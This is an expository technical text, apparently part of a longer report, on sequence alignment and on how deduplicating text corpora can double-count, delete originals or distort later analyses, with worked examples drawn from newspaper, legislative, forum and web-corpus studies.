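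With these errors and changes, the two versions of the sentence share no run of more than three words, so they have no 4-grams or 5-grams in common. Aligning them word by word, with the scores from the library example, gives only 9 points out of a possible 34. The best alignment stops at "said", two-thirds of the way through, because the differences after that word subtract more points than the remaining matches add.

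A character alignment works much better. With the scores that Smith and colleagues used, which are the same as in the later study of bills, 88 of the 98 characters in the shorter version match, adding 176 points. Eight mismatches subtract 8 and five short gaps subtract 26, which leaves 142 out of a possible 196. The alignment covers the whole sentence except for a final "s". Most scanning errors change a few letters and leave their neighbours intact, so they lower the score only slightly. The alignment can continue through even frequent errors, as long as the matching characters between them add more points than the errors subtract.

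### How the newspaper study made alignment affordable

The newspaper collection contained 1.6 billion words, or about 38,000 per issue. At six characters per word, a full matrix for two issues would have about 53 billion cells. A computer that filled a billion cells a second would need nearly a minute for each pair, and more than 12 years for the 7.5 million pairs produced by the best compromise in the search.

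Smith and colleagues avoided most of this work by reusing the n-grams from the search. If an n-gram occurred exactly once in each of the two issues, they forced the alignment to pass through that pair of positions. The program then fills in only the parts of the matrix between these anchors. For a shared article of 6,000 characters, the full matrix has 36 million cells. With an anchor every 200 characters, the program fills in only 30 blocks of 40,000 cells, or 1.2 million.

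The shortcut depends on finding n-grams that occur only once in each text, and boilerplate may have few of them. *Word-Level Alignment of OCR and Ground Truth under Zoning and Reading-Order Errors* (Fonseca Cacho, 2026) compared several programs that match scanned words to a correct transcript. On an artificial page of boilerplate with a small vocabulary, the programs that used unique words or n-grams as anchors did badly, and an older method that searched a small window around its last match did best.

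Alignment produces pairs of passages, but a popular poem might appear in thirty newspapers. To group such copies, Smith and colleagues sorted the pairs by length, longest first, and linked any that had a passage in common. They treated two passages in the same issue as the same text if they overlapped by at least 80%. Suppose one issue matches a second paper from character 1,000 to 2,000 and a third paper from 1,100 to 2,000. These passages overlap by 900 characters, 90% of the longer one, so all three papers join one group, even if the program never aligned the second paper with the third.

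The rule works less well for excerpts. In 1858, a telegraph operator's mistake led newspapers to print only the first half of Queen Victoria's message to President Buchanan, and the full text was printed later. A paper with the full text would match some papers on half the message and others on all of it. These two matching passages overlap by about 50% of the longer one, so the program would put the half and full versions in separate groups.

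### Finding a second shared passage

The traceback returns one alignment per pair of texts. If two newspapers share a speech and a recipe, printed in opposite orders, the program reports only the higher-scoring one. It also reports only one if the order matches but a long enough stretch of unrelated text separates them. Smith and colleagues noticed only one such case in their newspapers, two parodies of one poem in the same issue, but they didn't measure how often it happened.

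To find another alignment, Smith and Waterman suggested starting a second traceback from the next-largest number that doesn't belong to the first. In the library example, the next-largest numbers are 7 and 6, and they all lead back to the same alignment, so a program has to recognise and skip them. Waterman and Eggert solved this by excluding every pair of units that an earlier alignment had used and recalculating the affected cells. This takes little extra time because most of the matrix stays the same. In their example, only 63 of 576 cells needed recalculating. For two sequences of 1,000 units, they estimated that finding ten alignments of 20 units each would add about 4,000 steps to the original million.

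Glinos used a stricter rule to find copied passages in suspected plagiarism. Once an alignment has used a word, no other alignment may use it. This leaves four regions of the matrix, at the corners around the first alignment, and the program searches each one in the same way until it has covered the whole matrix. It keeps only alignments with at least 40 words and punctuation marks from each text. For long documents, it processes the matrix in strips and carries the scores at the edge of one strip to the next, so that a passage crossing the boundary stays in one piece.

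The two rules give different results if a page quotes the same post twice. Waterman and Eggert's method can find both quotations, because each pairs the words of the post with different words on the page. Under Glinos's rule, the words of the post can't be matched again after the first quotation, so the second goes unreported. This stricter rule prevents overlapping alignments within one pair of documents, but a project that needs to find every copy can't rely on it.

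Glinos tested the program on 5,185 pairs of documents from a 2013 plagiarism competition. Recall is the share of the copied text that the program found, and precision is the share of the reported text that was actually copied.

| Type of copying | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copies | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Random changes to words and their order | 0.707 | 0.973 |
| Machine translation through two other languages and back | 0.751 | 0.973 |
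| Summaries | 0.056 | 0.979 |

The total also includes 1,000 pairs with no copying, on which the program reported copying only five times. The whole test took about 22 minutes on an ordinary computer, and the combined score was slightly better than the best result from the competition. Repeated alignment is therefore practical for thousands of pairs of moderate length, but not for every pair in a web corpus.

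### Why the order of the text matters

The program failed on summaries because they take points from throughout the source and reorder them. An alignment can only move forward through both texts, so no single alignment can include both a sentence that has moved and the text it moved past.

Scanning software can cause the same problem by reading a page in the wrong order. If an article has two columns, for example, the software may read straight across both, alternating lines from the left and right. An alignment with a correct copy can then match only one column and treats the other column's lines as gaps, so about half the article stays unmatched.

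In 2019, Fonseca Cacho measured the effect of such errors with the window-based method. Its average accuracy was 98.5% on documents in the right order and 81% on documents with their sections out of order. The later paper points out that the 2019 measure counted a word as a success if it received any match, even a wrong one, so both figures may be too high. The window-based method isn't Smith-Waterman, but both misalign text when a block has moved a long way.

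### Why a score threshold is also a minimum length

Each matching character adds to the score, so a long passage scores more than a short one that matches equally well. With 2 points per match, a threshold of 1,000 requires at least 500 matching characters, or roughly 80 words. An exact copy of a 60-word notice scores about 720 and falls below the threshold, while a 2,000-character passage with 600 wrong characters scores 2,200, well above it.

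Dividing the score by the highest possible score for that length separates match quality from length. The notice then gets 1 and the faulty passage gets 0.55. A project that deletes text needs both numbers, since a short perfect match may be a stock phrase and a long poor match may include a lot of text that the two documents don't share.

Chance matches matter much less at these lengths. Waterman and Eggert report that the best score between unrelated sequences grows only with the logarithm of their lengths. For DNA in which all four letters are equally common, their formula gives an average best score of about 16 for two sequences of 1,000 letters and about 25 for two of 10,000. At 1 point per match, exact copies would score 1,000 and 10,000. The constants for English text would be different, but a score in the hundreds is still very unlikely to occur by chance.

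High-scoring alignments can still be of no interest. In their study of Congress, Smith and colleagues had people label 3,400 of the alignments related to the Affordable Care Act. Most were boilerplate, such as definitions and effective dates, or preambles and junk. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea. Other pairs matched almost completely but differed in an important word. For example, two bills proposed the same training programme, one for paediatrics and the other for dentistry.

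The researchers then tested whether the Smith-Waterman score alone could identify the shared ideas. It classified 87.4% of the alignments correctly, only slightly better than the roughly 84% that would come from rejecting every alignment. Accuracy rose to 92% after a separate program had filtered out the boilerplate. According to the paper's text, this version missed only 2.7% of the shared ideas, but the table gives a detection rate of 65%, which means it missed 35%. The table must be right, because only its figures are consistent with 92% accuracy when 16% of the cases are positive.

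### Resemblance without direction

The score also doesn't show who copied whom, because swapping A and B flips the matrix along its diagonal and leaves the best score unchanged. Both texts may also have copied a third. Rosson, Mäkelä and colleagues (2023), in *Reception Reader*, describe this problem in a collection of 961 million matches between books printed in Britain before 1800, which they found with a faster approximation of local alignment. If 300 books quote the same biblical verse, comparing them in pairs produces 44,850 matches, none of which is evidence that one author had read another.

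*Reception Reader* uses publication years to separate a book's possible sources from the works that may have borrowed from it. But a copy may have been published years after the text was written. The collection includes editions of David Hume's *Two Essays* from 1777 and 1789, although Hume died in 1776. A book from 1780 that quoted the 1777 edition would look like a source for the 1789 edition.

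### Fingerprint chains as a substitute for alignment

Alignment is too slow to run on a whole web corpus, but it can provide the correct answers for testing a faster method. Olsen and colleagues used it to test FindMyText, which looks for chains of matching fingerprints (n-gram hashes selected by winnowing). They counted two texts as sharing a passage if their Smith-Waterman score was above 1,000, which corresponds to about half a page, and as sharing none if it was below 100, which still allows a sentence or two in common.

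In one example, the researchers took about 175 words from a Wikipedia article on an episode of *The Simpsons*, added stray hyphens and page numbers, changed some capitals, and put several paragraphs about ball bearings and gardening in front. The two versions still scored 1,007. In another example, they reordered and paraphrased the entire article. The new version told the same story and kept many of the same words, but it scored only 79.

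A chain is a rough version of the path through a score matrix. In the library example, the first two matches lie on one diagonal and the last three on the next, because "now" shifts everything after it by one place. Along a diagonal, the difference between the positions in the two texts stays constant. FindMyText links two shared fingerprints if they are at most 30 characters apart and this difference changes by no more than 10. The score is the size of the largest group of linked fingerprints.

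On scientific papers, chains separated the two kinds of pairs almost perfectly, while a plain count of shared fingerprints did worse than guessing. The difference was smaller on the other two corpora. The plain count had an AUC of 0.868 on Wikipedia articles and 0.907 on general web pages, while chains had 0.998 and 0.999. When the researchers set each method to catch 99% of the true matches, 98% to 100% of the pairs found using chains were correct, depending on the corpus, compared with 51% to 76% for the plain count.

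Methods that search for similar documents did far worse. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by shared words, had an AUC of 0.066 on Wikipedia. A search that compared the embeddings of whole documents had an AUC of 0.000, so it ranked essentially every false match above every true one. The researchers designed the test to produce this result, using reworked articles that, as whole documents, resembled their sources more closely than the true matches did.

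Shorter passages made the plain count less reliable but hardly affected the chains. When the threshold for a match was lowered from 1,000 to 500, the count's AUC fell to 0.564 on Wikipedia and 0.122 on scientific papers, while the chains' AUC was still 0.996 and 0.982. Even the lower threshold excludes every pair that scores between 100 and 500. Many ordinary quotations would fall in that range, so the test can't show how well the chains detect them.

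FindMyText searched 50.7 million web pages for a text in about 0.45 seconds. If the text and every page had only 2,000 characters, the shortest length in the collection, aligning the text with each page would take 200 trillion steps, or more than two days at a billion steps a second.

Chaining also handles insertions differently from alignment. An inserted phrase of 50 characters, like the one in the Affordable Care Act, changes the difference in positions by 50, well above the limit of 10. FindMyText would report two chains, one on each side of the phrase, while Smith-Waterman with affine gap penalties reports a single span that contains it.

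## From alignments to deletions: double counting and lost originals

An alignment shows where two texts match. Before deleting anything, a program also has to determine how many copies of the passage exist, which of them should stay, and whether everything inside each alignment span is shared. A program that deletes text straight from a list of alignments can remove originals and new writing even if every alignment is correct. Some of the examples below use invented texts, and their arithmetic doesn't come from a published study.

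### Counting the same words many times

Suppose ten documents contain the same 100-word passage. Aligning every pair gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 alignments, and each one marks 100 words in each of its two documents, for a total of 9,000 marked words. But the ten copies contain only 1,000 words, and only 900 of those are surplus if one copy should stay.

For n copies of a passage of L words:

marked words = n(n − 1)L

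existing words = nL

surplus words = (n − 1)L

The tally is therefore n times the true surplus. The wedding advice in C4 has 61 words and occurs 61,036 times, so about 3.7 million words are surplus, but aligning every pair of copies would mark 227 billion words. According to Lee and colleagues, C4 has 360 million documents with an average of 486 tokens, or about 175 billion tokens, so the tally for this one passage would exceed the size of the corpus.

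A total like that is obviously wrong, but a smaller double count can go unnoticed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a web corpus for training language models, considers a rule that drops any document if more than 20% of it is duplicated. Suppose a 600-word forum post quotes 100 words from an earlier message, which is 17% of the post. If one other reply quotes the same words, the program aligns the post with both the message and the reply, and counts the 100 words twice. The total is then 200 words, or 33%, and the rule would delete the post, including 500 words that occur nowhere else. If five other replies quote the same words, the count reaches 600 and the whole post appears to be duplicated. Jiang and Everts warned of this result when they removed quotations from their Tesla forum.

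Overlapping matches can also inflate the count of shared tokens between just two documents. A shared passage of 100 tokens contains 51 runs of 50 tokens, and a program that recorded each run separately would count 2,550 tokens in each document.

Merging the marked intervals within each document before counting prevents double counting. The program sorts the intervals by starting position and extends the current one while the next overlaps it. *Suffix Array Substring*, documentation for the open-source deduplication tool text-dedup, gives an example in which eight overlapping intervals with a total length of 84 merge into one of length 21.

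The tool can also be set to drop only the intervals that lie wholly inside another, which leaves all eight in this example. According to the documentation, this can be useful because 2–5 might not be a duplicate even if 2–4 and 3–5 both are. A merged interval is right for counting words, but a program shouldn't assume that the whole interval occurs anywhere else.

Merging reduces the 9,000 marked words to 1,000. To reduce them to 900, the program must group the ten occurrences as duplicates of one passage and subtract the copy that stays. This is harder when the copies differ in length. Suppose two documents contain the full 100 words and a third quotes only the first 40. Words 1 to 40 occur three times and words 41 to 100 occur twice, so the surplus is 2 × 40 + 60 = 140 words. Treating the group as three copies of a 100-word passage would give 200. Splitting the passage wherever any copy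 starts or ends avoids this error, because all the words in a piece then occur the same number of times.

### Deleting both sides of a match

An alignment marks a shared passage in both texts. If ten documents share a 100-word passage and a program deletes every marked copy, it removes 1,000 words instead of the 900 that are redundant, and the passage disappears from the corpus.

If the program deletes a randomly chosen side of each alignment, it will still almost always delete all ten copies. Each copy is aligned with the other nine, so it survives only if the program spares it nine times, which has a probability of 1 in 512. No two copies can both survive, because the program deletes one side of the alignment between them. The chance that any of the ten survives is therefore 10/512, or about 2%. If the program instead follows a fixed order, such as always sparing the document that comes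 first in a list, exactly one copy survives.

Published descriptions of the most widely used program for removing repeated passages differ on whether it keeps a copy. In their paper, Lee and colleagues write that when two documents share a long enough string, it "is removed from one of them". But text-dedup, which runs their code, quotes their advice to delete every duplicate sequence found. They acknowledge that this breaks the flow of the text. If " to go to the " counted as a duplicate, "Alice wanted to go to the store" would become "Alice wantedstore".

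The paper's figures also suggest that every copy is removed. It gives 7.18% both as the share of C4's tokens in repeated passages and as the share removed. If one copy of each passage had been kept, the share removed would be smaller. For passages with two copies, it would be half as large.

Later projects describe the method the same way. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* states that its MinHash step keeps one copy of a duplicated document, while its exact-match step, based on Lee and colleagues' method, removes every copy of a duplicated passage. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another web corpus, adapts the same code and lists keeping the first occurrence as one of its changes. Users of the original code should therefore expect it to remove every copy of a duplicated passage.

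*UnifiedCrawl* (Tessema, Kedia and Chung, 2024) used this code through text-dedup to build corpora for seven languages that are rare on the web. It reports removing "all duplicate occurrences" above a minimum length. Its Amharic text, drawn from 43 Common Crawl archives, shrank from 4 gigabytes to 1.8 after removal within each archive, and to 0.6 after removal across archives.

The second step is more worrying. A page that stays online appears in many archives, so removing every occurrence deletes the page completely and favours text the crawler captured only once. If the passages removed in this step had occurred three times each on average, keeping one copy of each would have preserved 0.4 gigabytes, two-thirds the size of the final corpus.

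The minimum length may have made this worse. Tessema and colleagues set it to 50 without giving a unit. The text-dedup program measures length in bytes, and an Amharic letter normally takes three, so the program may have deleted any sequence of about 17 letters that occurred twice. Different people often write the same sequence of that length independently.

The resulting corpus was still useful, since training on it lowered the perplexity of a 4.5-billion-parameter language model on Amharic text from 35.6 to 19.6. But the researchers didn't train a model on a version that kept one copy, so the effect of deleting every copy is unknown. The advice that text-dedup quotes justifies deleting every copy on the grounds that it removes "relatively little text", which isn't true of a corpus that shrank by 85%.

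### How splitting a corpus changes what survives

Large projects often divide a corpus into parts, called shards, and remove repeated passages within each shard separately. Wang and colleagues worked out what happens if a passage survives only when it has no other copy in its shard. For C copies distributed at random among N shards, the average number that survive is

C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

A copy survives if each of the other C − 1 copies falls into a different shard from it. Each does so with probability 1 − 1/N, so the copy's chance of survival is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1), and the average number of survivors is C(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

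If each shard keeps its first copy instead, as in *GneissWeb*, the average is N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^C), the expected number of shards that receive at least one copy. The table applies both formulas to 100 shards. Wang and colleagues give only the first formula.

| Copies in the corpus | Average kept if a passage must be alone in its shard | Average kept if each shard keeps its first copy |
|---|---|---|
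| 2 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 9.14 | 9.56 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 100.0 |

The two rules have nearly the same effect on rare passages but opposite effects on common ones. A passage with 1,000 copies has at least a 95% chance of disappearing completely under the first rule, while about 100 copies remain under the second.

The average of 1.98 also obscures the fact that some passages disappear entirely. Two copies fall into the same shard 1% of the time, and the program then deletes both. Otherwise it keeps both, so it never leaves exactly one, which is the goal of deduplication. In a corpus with a million passages that each appear twice, about 10,000 would disappear. *Olmo 3* used 56 shards and removed all occurrences of any passage repeated within a shard. If it assigned documents to shards at random, a passage with two copies had a 1.8% chance of losing both.

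The formula is idealised, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes random shards. If a project put all of a website's pages into one shard, it would delete every copy of any passage repeated on that site. Wang and colleagues also cite GneissWeb as an example of sharded removal, but GneissWeb uses the rule in the last column, not the one in their formula.

To make sure that a copy stays, a program has to choose it before deleting any others. Wang and colleagues' method sorts the occurrences of each passage by document number and always keeps at least the first. After the deletions, a program can search for one copy from each group to confirm that it's still there.

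### Deleting a reply between two quotations

People who answer a message point by point often write their reply between two quoted blocks. In the original message, the second block directly follows the first, so an alignment can span both blocks, with the reply as a gap.

Whether it does so depends on the gap penalty. Smith and colleagues charged 5 points for opening a gap and 0.5 for each further character, so a reply of 300 characters would cost

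5 + 0.5 × 299 = 154.5

At 2 points per match, a quoted block of 78 characters, or about 13 words, adds 156 points. If the blocks on both sides of the reply are at least that long, a single alignment through both scores higher than either block alone. Its span in the post includes the reply, so deleting the span would delete everything the person wrote. With two blocks of exactly 78 characters, the reply makes up 66% of the 456-character span.

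Longer quotations let the alignment span longer replies. With these penalties, it crosses any reply shorter than 4b − 9 characters, where b is the number of matching characters in the shorter block. If two quoted paragraphs have 500 characters each, the alignment can span a reply of up to 1,990 characters between them, or more than 300 words. The low penalty suited Smith and colleagues because they wanted to find whole reprinted articles, not to delete them.

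One remedy is to delete only the matched characters. This leaves the reply untouched, but it also leaves behind every small difference between the copies. In the temperance story of 1847, ten scattered characters of a 98-character sentence would remain. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which presents a Chinese and English language model, rejected exact-match removal for its Chinese data because of such remnants. Extraction often drops a word or two from a web page, so copies of the same text no longer match completely, and the leftover words made the text much harder to read. *MAP-Neo* compared similar lines instead.

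Another remedy is to split the alignment at long gaps and delete each part whole. With a limit of 30 characters, this keeps the 300-character reply and deletes the leftovers from scanning errors. But it would also delete "No, it doesn't.", which has only 15 characters. A study of opinions needs a lower limit, or a rule that keeps any insertion on its own line.

Some pipelines delete unmatched text deliberately. *Olmo 3*'s developers deleted repeated sequences of at least 500 bytes, along with the text between them if repeats made up at least 80% of the whole stretch. Under this rule, a 300-character reply between two repeated 600-character passages would be deleted, since 1,200 of the 1,500 characters are repeated.

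*FLUX* (2026), which describes the preparation of another web corpus, applies a similar limit to paragraphs. The program divides each paragraph into shingles and looks them up in a Bloom filter, a compact record of the shingles it has already processed. If more than 80% are in the filter, the program discards the paragraph. Suppose a paragraph quotes 165 words from text already in the filter and adds 35 new ones. With 5-word shingles, 161 of its 196 shingles come from the quotation, or 82%, so the program discards the new words along with the quotation. If enough paragraphs in a document exceed the limit, the program drops the whole document.

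Wang and colleagues avoid fragments by deleting less. Their program marks surplus lines or sentences, then deletes only marked runs of at least 100 characters, leaving shorter duplicates in place. This rule protects text that matches nothing else, except for some numbers. Before comparing ordinary text, the program replaces numbers such as dates and prices with a placeholder. Two sentences that differ only in a price therefore count as copies, and if one is deleted, its price is lost.

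### Groups whose members have nothing in common

Most programs turn matching pairs into groups much as Smith and colleagues did, by linking pairs that share a text. A deduplication program then keeps one document from each group. In an example from the documentation of chip maker Cerebras' *data deduplication pipeline*, the pairs (A, B), (A, C) and (A, E) form the group A, B, C, E, although B, C and E are not paired with one another.

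Linking recovers some of the pairs that a search like MinHash misses, because two documents still end up in one group if both match a third. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes a corpus of Nordic languages whose developers also needed linking because their program compared two shards at a time, so no single comparison could find copies in three shards. They merged any groups that shared a document, explaining that keeping one document from each separate group would have let many more duplicates through.

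Linking can go wrong when two documents match different parts of a third. Suppose A and C are different 500-word articles, and B is a digest that reprints both. A program that searches for shared passages matches B with each article, so linking puts all three in one group. If the program keeps B, no text is lost, but if it keeps A, it deletes B and C, and the second article disappears. If it picks one of the three at random, it loses an article two times out of three.

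A high threshold on Jaccard similarity prevents this in short chains. If A and B have a similarity of at least 0.8, and B and C do too, then A and C have a similarity of at least 0.6. But each further link allows the two ends of the chain to differ more. Suppose a news page of 1,000 words drops its oldest 100 words every hour and adds 100 new ones. Two consecutive versions have a similarity of 0.82, so they match. The first and eleventh versions share no news text, yet linking puts all eleven in one group. Together they contain 2,000 words of distinct text, and keeping only one version deletes half of it.

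Most groups of near-duplicates can't contain chains because they have only two documents. In C4, Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million such pairs, but also 280 groups with more than 5,000 documents, the largest of which had 250,933. Checking the largest groups by hand is therefore an efficient way to look for chains.

A safer rule is to keep one document, delete only those that match it directly, and repeat with whatever remains. For the news page, this keeps the first version, deletes the second, keeps the third and so on. Six versions stay and no text is lost. This leaves more repetition, since the six versions total 6,000 words. Removing repeated passages instead of whole pages would avoid both the loss of text and the repetition, provided one copy of each passage stays.

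### Judging a pair on all its fragments

It also helps to be stricter about which pairs to link. Long texts often share several fragments, and any one of them might be only a quotation. Shu, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) looked for reprints of David Hume's essays in other eighteenth-century books and in newspapers. In *Pair-Level Essay-Scale Republication and Reuse from Fragmented Historical Text Reuse*, they combined all the fragments shared by two texts into one judgment about the pair.

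For each pair, their program measures how much of the essay the fragments cover, how long a continuous stretch they form, whether they occur in the same order in both texts, and how many sections of the document they come from. It also looks for titles, headings and signs of quotation. It then applies fixed rules to decide whether the pair is a reprint. One rule accepts a pair if the fragments cover at least 30% of the essay, aren't spread over too many sections, and don't look like mere quotations.

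The rules selected 771 of the 22,735 pairs of books that shared at least one fragment. A language model given the five best fragments of each pair selected 14,886. On pairs that historians had already labelled, 87% of the rules' selections were correct, compared with 36% of the language model's, but the rules found only 78% of the real reprints, while the language model found 98%. For a project that deletes text, false matches are a greater concern than missed reprints, so the rules are the better approach.

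In the newspapers, the rules selected 176 pairs, and a researcher confirmed that all of them were real reuse. This check wasn't blind, and the researchers had refined the rules on some of the difficult book pairs used for testing, so the results may somewhat overstate the rules' accuracy. The researchers also checked rejected pairs, deliberately choosing difficult cases. Of the 46 on which they could reach a verdict, eight were real reprints.

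Shu and colleagues also found that real reprints are often incomplete. The median newspaper version contained 46% of the essay, and only 37 of 175 contained more than 80%. Putting an essay and its reprint in one duplicate group is therefore risky even when the match is correct, because a program that kept the newspaper version would typically delete more than half of the essay.

### Keeping the copy and deleting the original

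Which of two identical copies the program keeps doesn't affect the total word count, but it does affect any analysis by author, outlet or date. Suppose Ana writes a forum message of 120 words, and Ben quotes all of it and adds 30 words of disagreement. If the program deletes Ana's copy, the corpus has all 150 words under Ben's name. A study of opinion on the forum would attribute Ana's view to Ben, who rejects it.

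The alignment can't prevent this, because its score is the same in both directions. The usual evidence of direction is the date, which often contradicts what researchers expect. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) studied how the Slovenian Press Agency reuses reports from other agencies. They compared 1,037 of its English articles with 237,551 articles it had received from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. They used sentence embeddings to match sentences across languages, and compared only articles from the same day.

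This gave 8,432 matched pairs of sentences. The researchers then rejected every pair in which the Slovenian article predated the agency's receipt of the foreign one, since the foreign article could not have been the source. This removed more than half of the pairs and left 4,004. Keeping only the earliest foreign article for each Slovenian sentence left 1,087 pairs.

A program that treated every match as copying from abroad would have wrongly removed some of the Slovenian journalists' own sentences. The paper's table counts 1,117 of their sentences in the rejected matches and 989 in the accepted ones. A sentence can be in both groups, because it may match one foreign article that came earlier and another that came later. But even if all 989 were in both groups, 128 sentences would have no earlier match, and judging by the dates alone, it would be wrong to delete those as copies.

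The number of pairs is also a poor measure of copying. The 4,004 accepted pairs involve only 989 Slovenian sentences, so each sentence is counted about four times on average. The paper's summary reports reuse in 52% of the agency's articles, but the table lists 387 articles with an accepted match, which is 37% of 1,037.

Passing the date check doesn't prove copying either. Kuntur and colleagues matched sentences by meaning, and two journalists who report the same event may write similar sentences independently. Their measure was also poor at recognising paraphrases. In a test on 1,000 pairs of English texts, paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.81 and non-paraphrases 0.78. In one non-paraphrase pair, "I can easily believe it" had become a statement of disbelief. The foreign articles' dates also record when the Slovenian agency received them, so a report might have been on the web for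 an hour before its recorded time.

Many deduplication programs don't use dates and simply keep whichever copy comes first in the input file. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured the effect on code, using projects that store every version of every file. Chopra tested a deduplication script released by BigCode, a project that builds training data from public code. The script groups similar files by MinHash and keeps the first file in each group. Chopra sorted the versions by hash value, which is unrelated to time, so the choice of which version to keep was effectively random.

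The current version survived for only 40% to 52% of files. For the others, a model trained on the result would learn from outdated code, possibly including errors that programmers had since fixed. When Chopra kept the newest member of each group instead, the share rose to 94%, with almost no extra computation. The remaining 6% may come from groups that contain versions of several similar files, where only one file can keep its current version.

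Programs therefore need to sort the documents before removing duplicates, and the right order depends on the purpose. A code corpus should put the newest version first, while a study of authorship should put the earliest publication first. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep test data out of the training data, so when a passage occurred in both, they removed it from the training set and kept the copy in the test or validation set.

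If the dates are missing or too close together to show which text came first, other evidence may help. Forum software often marks quoted text, and an article may name its source. A missing name proves little, though, since 48 of the 175 newspaper reprints that Shu and colleagues checked for a mention of Hume had none. If the original still can't be identified, researchers can count the passage once in the corpus total, but they should leave it out of every comparison between authors.

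## Telling legitimate repetition from unwanted copies

Deleting copies can do harm even when a program aligns two texts correctly, finds every copy and keeps the original. Whether each copy is unwanted depends on whether the quantity the researcher is measuring should include it.

### One quotation in three studies

Suppose a minister says, "No family will lose its home because of this law." Forty newspapers print the sentence, and sixty people paste it into forum posts. The crawler fetches ten of the newspaper pages twice, so the corpus contains the sentence 110 times.

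A scraped corpus might contain 100 quotations of a minister's sentence by newspapers and forum users, plus ten extra copies from pages the scraper fetched again. A study of vocabulary should count the sentence once, because only the minister chose the words. A study of the minister's influence should count it 100 times, because each newspaper and forum user decided to repeat it, and should exclude the ten extra copies because nobody decided to make those. A study of public opinion on the forum shouldn't count the sentence as the users' own words, because many of them may have quoted it to attack it.

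| Study | Correct count | If nothing is removed | If one copy is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| Influence | 100 | 110 | 1 |
| Opinion on the forum | 0 | 60 | 0 or 1 |

Keeping one copy works for the first study but ruins the second. The opinion study shouldn't count the quotation but still needs it as context, because a reply such as "That's a lie" can't be interpreted without the sentence it answers. Posts that contain only the quotation are harder to classify because some users may post it to show agreement, so the researcher has to read a few before deciding how to treat them.

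### Complete word counts and incomplete articles

According to *deduplication*, a page in the documentation for the corpus search tool Sketch Engine, text that someone wrote once should count once, however many websites repost it. The program usually compares paragraphs, keeps the first copy and removes later ones, including those with minimal differences. If two websites owned by one company publish articles that share a paragraph, one of the articles loses it. This approach puts accurate word frequencies ahead of complete articles, but users can turn the removal off for corpora they build themselves.

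Researchers who study how journalists present a subject need articles with no paragraphs missing. *Deduplicating corpora* (2026) introduces Document Similarity, a program for this kind of research. It removes identical texts automatically but shows near-identical ones side by side so that the person compiling the corpus can decide which to keep. The automatic step is still unsafe for a study of influence, which has to count every word-for-word reprint of a news agency story.

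### Repeated sentences in Media Cloud

Media Cloud is an archive of online news that researchers use to measure attention, such as how many stories mention an event. Bhargava explains in *Tech Brief* that news sites had begun to include long excerpts in their links to other stories, sometimes the whole opening of the linked story. Media Cloud's earlier system extracted these excerpts as part of the article. Many of the links led to the most popular stories, so pages on other subjects appeared to cover the day's biggest news as well.

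The system therefore compared all stories from one source in each calendar week. If exactly the same sentence appeared in several of them, the system kept it only in the first story it had found. For topic collections, which gather stories on one subject, the system removed that first occurrence too, because repeated sentences had overwhelmed some earlier collections.

Link text fails the test for a study of attention, since a link isn't coverage. A quotation in an article passes it, but Bhargava acknowledges that the rule sometimes removed repeated quotes. If a newspaper printed the minister's sentence on its own in five stories in one week, a search for it would find one story, or none in a topic collection. The system would keep another copy if the newspaper used the sentence again the next week, or if a different newspaper used it. A search meant to count stories would therefore count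 the weeks in which each newspaper printed the quotation. The system would also keep a copy that added "the minister said on Tuesday" to the sentence, because the rule required an exact match.

Removing the first occurrence could also damage a linked story. If a link repeated the story's opening sentence, the rule for topic collections would delete that sentence from the story itself.

Bhargava judged that the rule helped far more than it hurt, but gave no count of the quotes it removed. Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Media Cloud 2.0*, report that the team switched off the old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the archive in September 2025. They describe no rule for repeated sentences in the new system, so the same search for a quotation might now give a different count.

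### When the repeated text names the source

Suppose a news service lets other websites republish its articles if they add a 60-word notice naming the service and the terms of use, and five hundred different articles carry that notice. A program that removes repeated passages would delete the notice and leave articles that no longer name their source. Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated strings can remove only the attribution, so that a language model learns the content without it. They didn't investigate how often this happens.

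Lee and colleagues also didn't distinguish between kinds of copying when they measured how much text their models had memorised. They counted phone numbers, common phrases and public figures' words all as a problem, although a developer might want a model to memorise the last of these. They point out that some tasks require memorisation, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

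When newspapers introduce the same quotation in different words, a program may also delete the quotation and leave only the introduction, such as "the minister told reporters on Tuesday".

Hadith are reports about the Prophet Muhammad that begin with a chain of attribution, which names the people who passed them on. Later Arabic books repeat both the chains and the reports. Belinkov, Magidow and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the History of the Arabic Language*, searched for repeated text in OpenITI, a corpus of about 1.5 billion words written over 1,400 years. They classed a 20-word phrase as boilerplate if it occurred at least 25 times word for word, and joined such phrases if they were no more than ten words apart. This method marked 28.5 million words, or 1.9% of the corpus, as boilerplate, including many hadith chains and verses of the Quran.

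The researchers set these passages aside mainly to save time in a slower search for approximate matches. The two steps together identified 292 million reused words, nearly a fifth of the corpus. The researchers then made a version of the corpus that kept only the earliest instance of each reused passage.

This was the right choice for a history of the language, because a seventh-century verse that appears in a fourteenth-century book isn't evidence of how people wrote in the fourteenth century. Removing the later copies made the boundaries between periods clearer, particularly the one between modern and earlier Arabic. Words stayed in use for an average of 1,190 years in the original corpus and for a very similar time without the reused text, so quotations of old books can't explain why Arabic words last so long. Belinkov and colleagues could rule this out only because they had kept both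 versions of the corpus.

A historian of religion might instead study which verses Muslim authors quoted most, and when. The 28.5 million words of "boilerplate" would then be among the most important in the corpus.

### Legislation, where the copying is the evidence

Political scientists often look for copied text in bills because it can show where a law came from. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a project from a data science fellowship, used the Smith-Waterman algorithm to compare more than 500,000 US state bills with one another and with 2,400 model bills written by lobbyists. It found that a 2015 Wisconsin bill banning most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, used nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group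 to study its influence on state law. Deduplicating the bills first would have removed the evidence that both projects needed.

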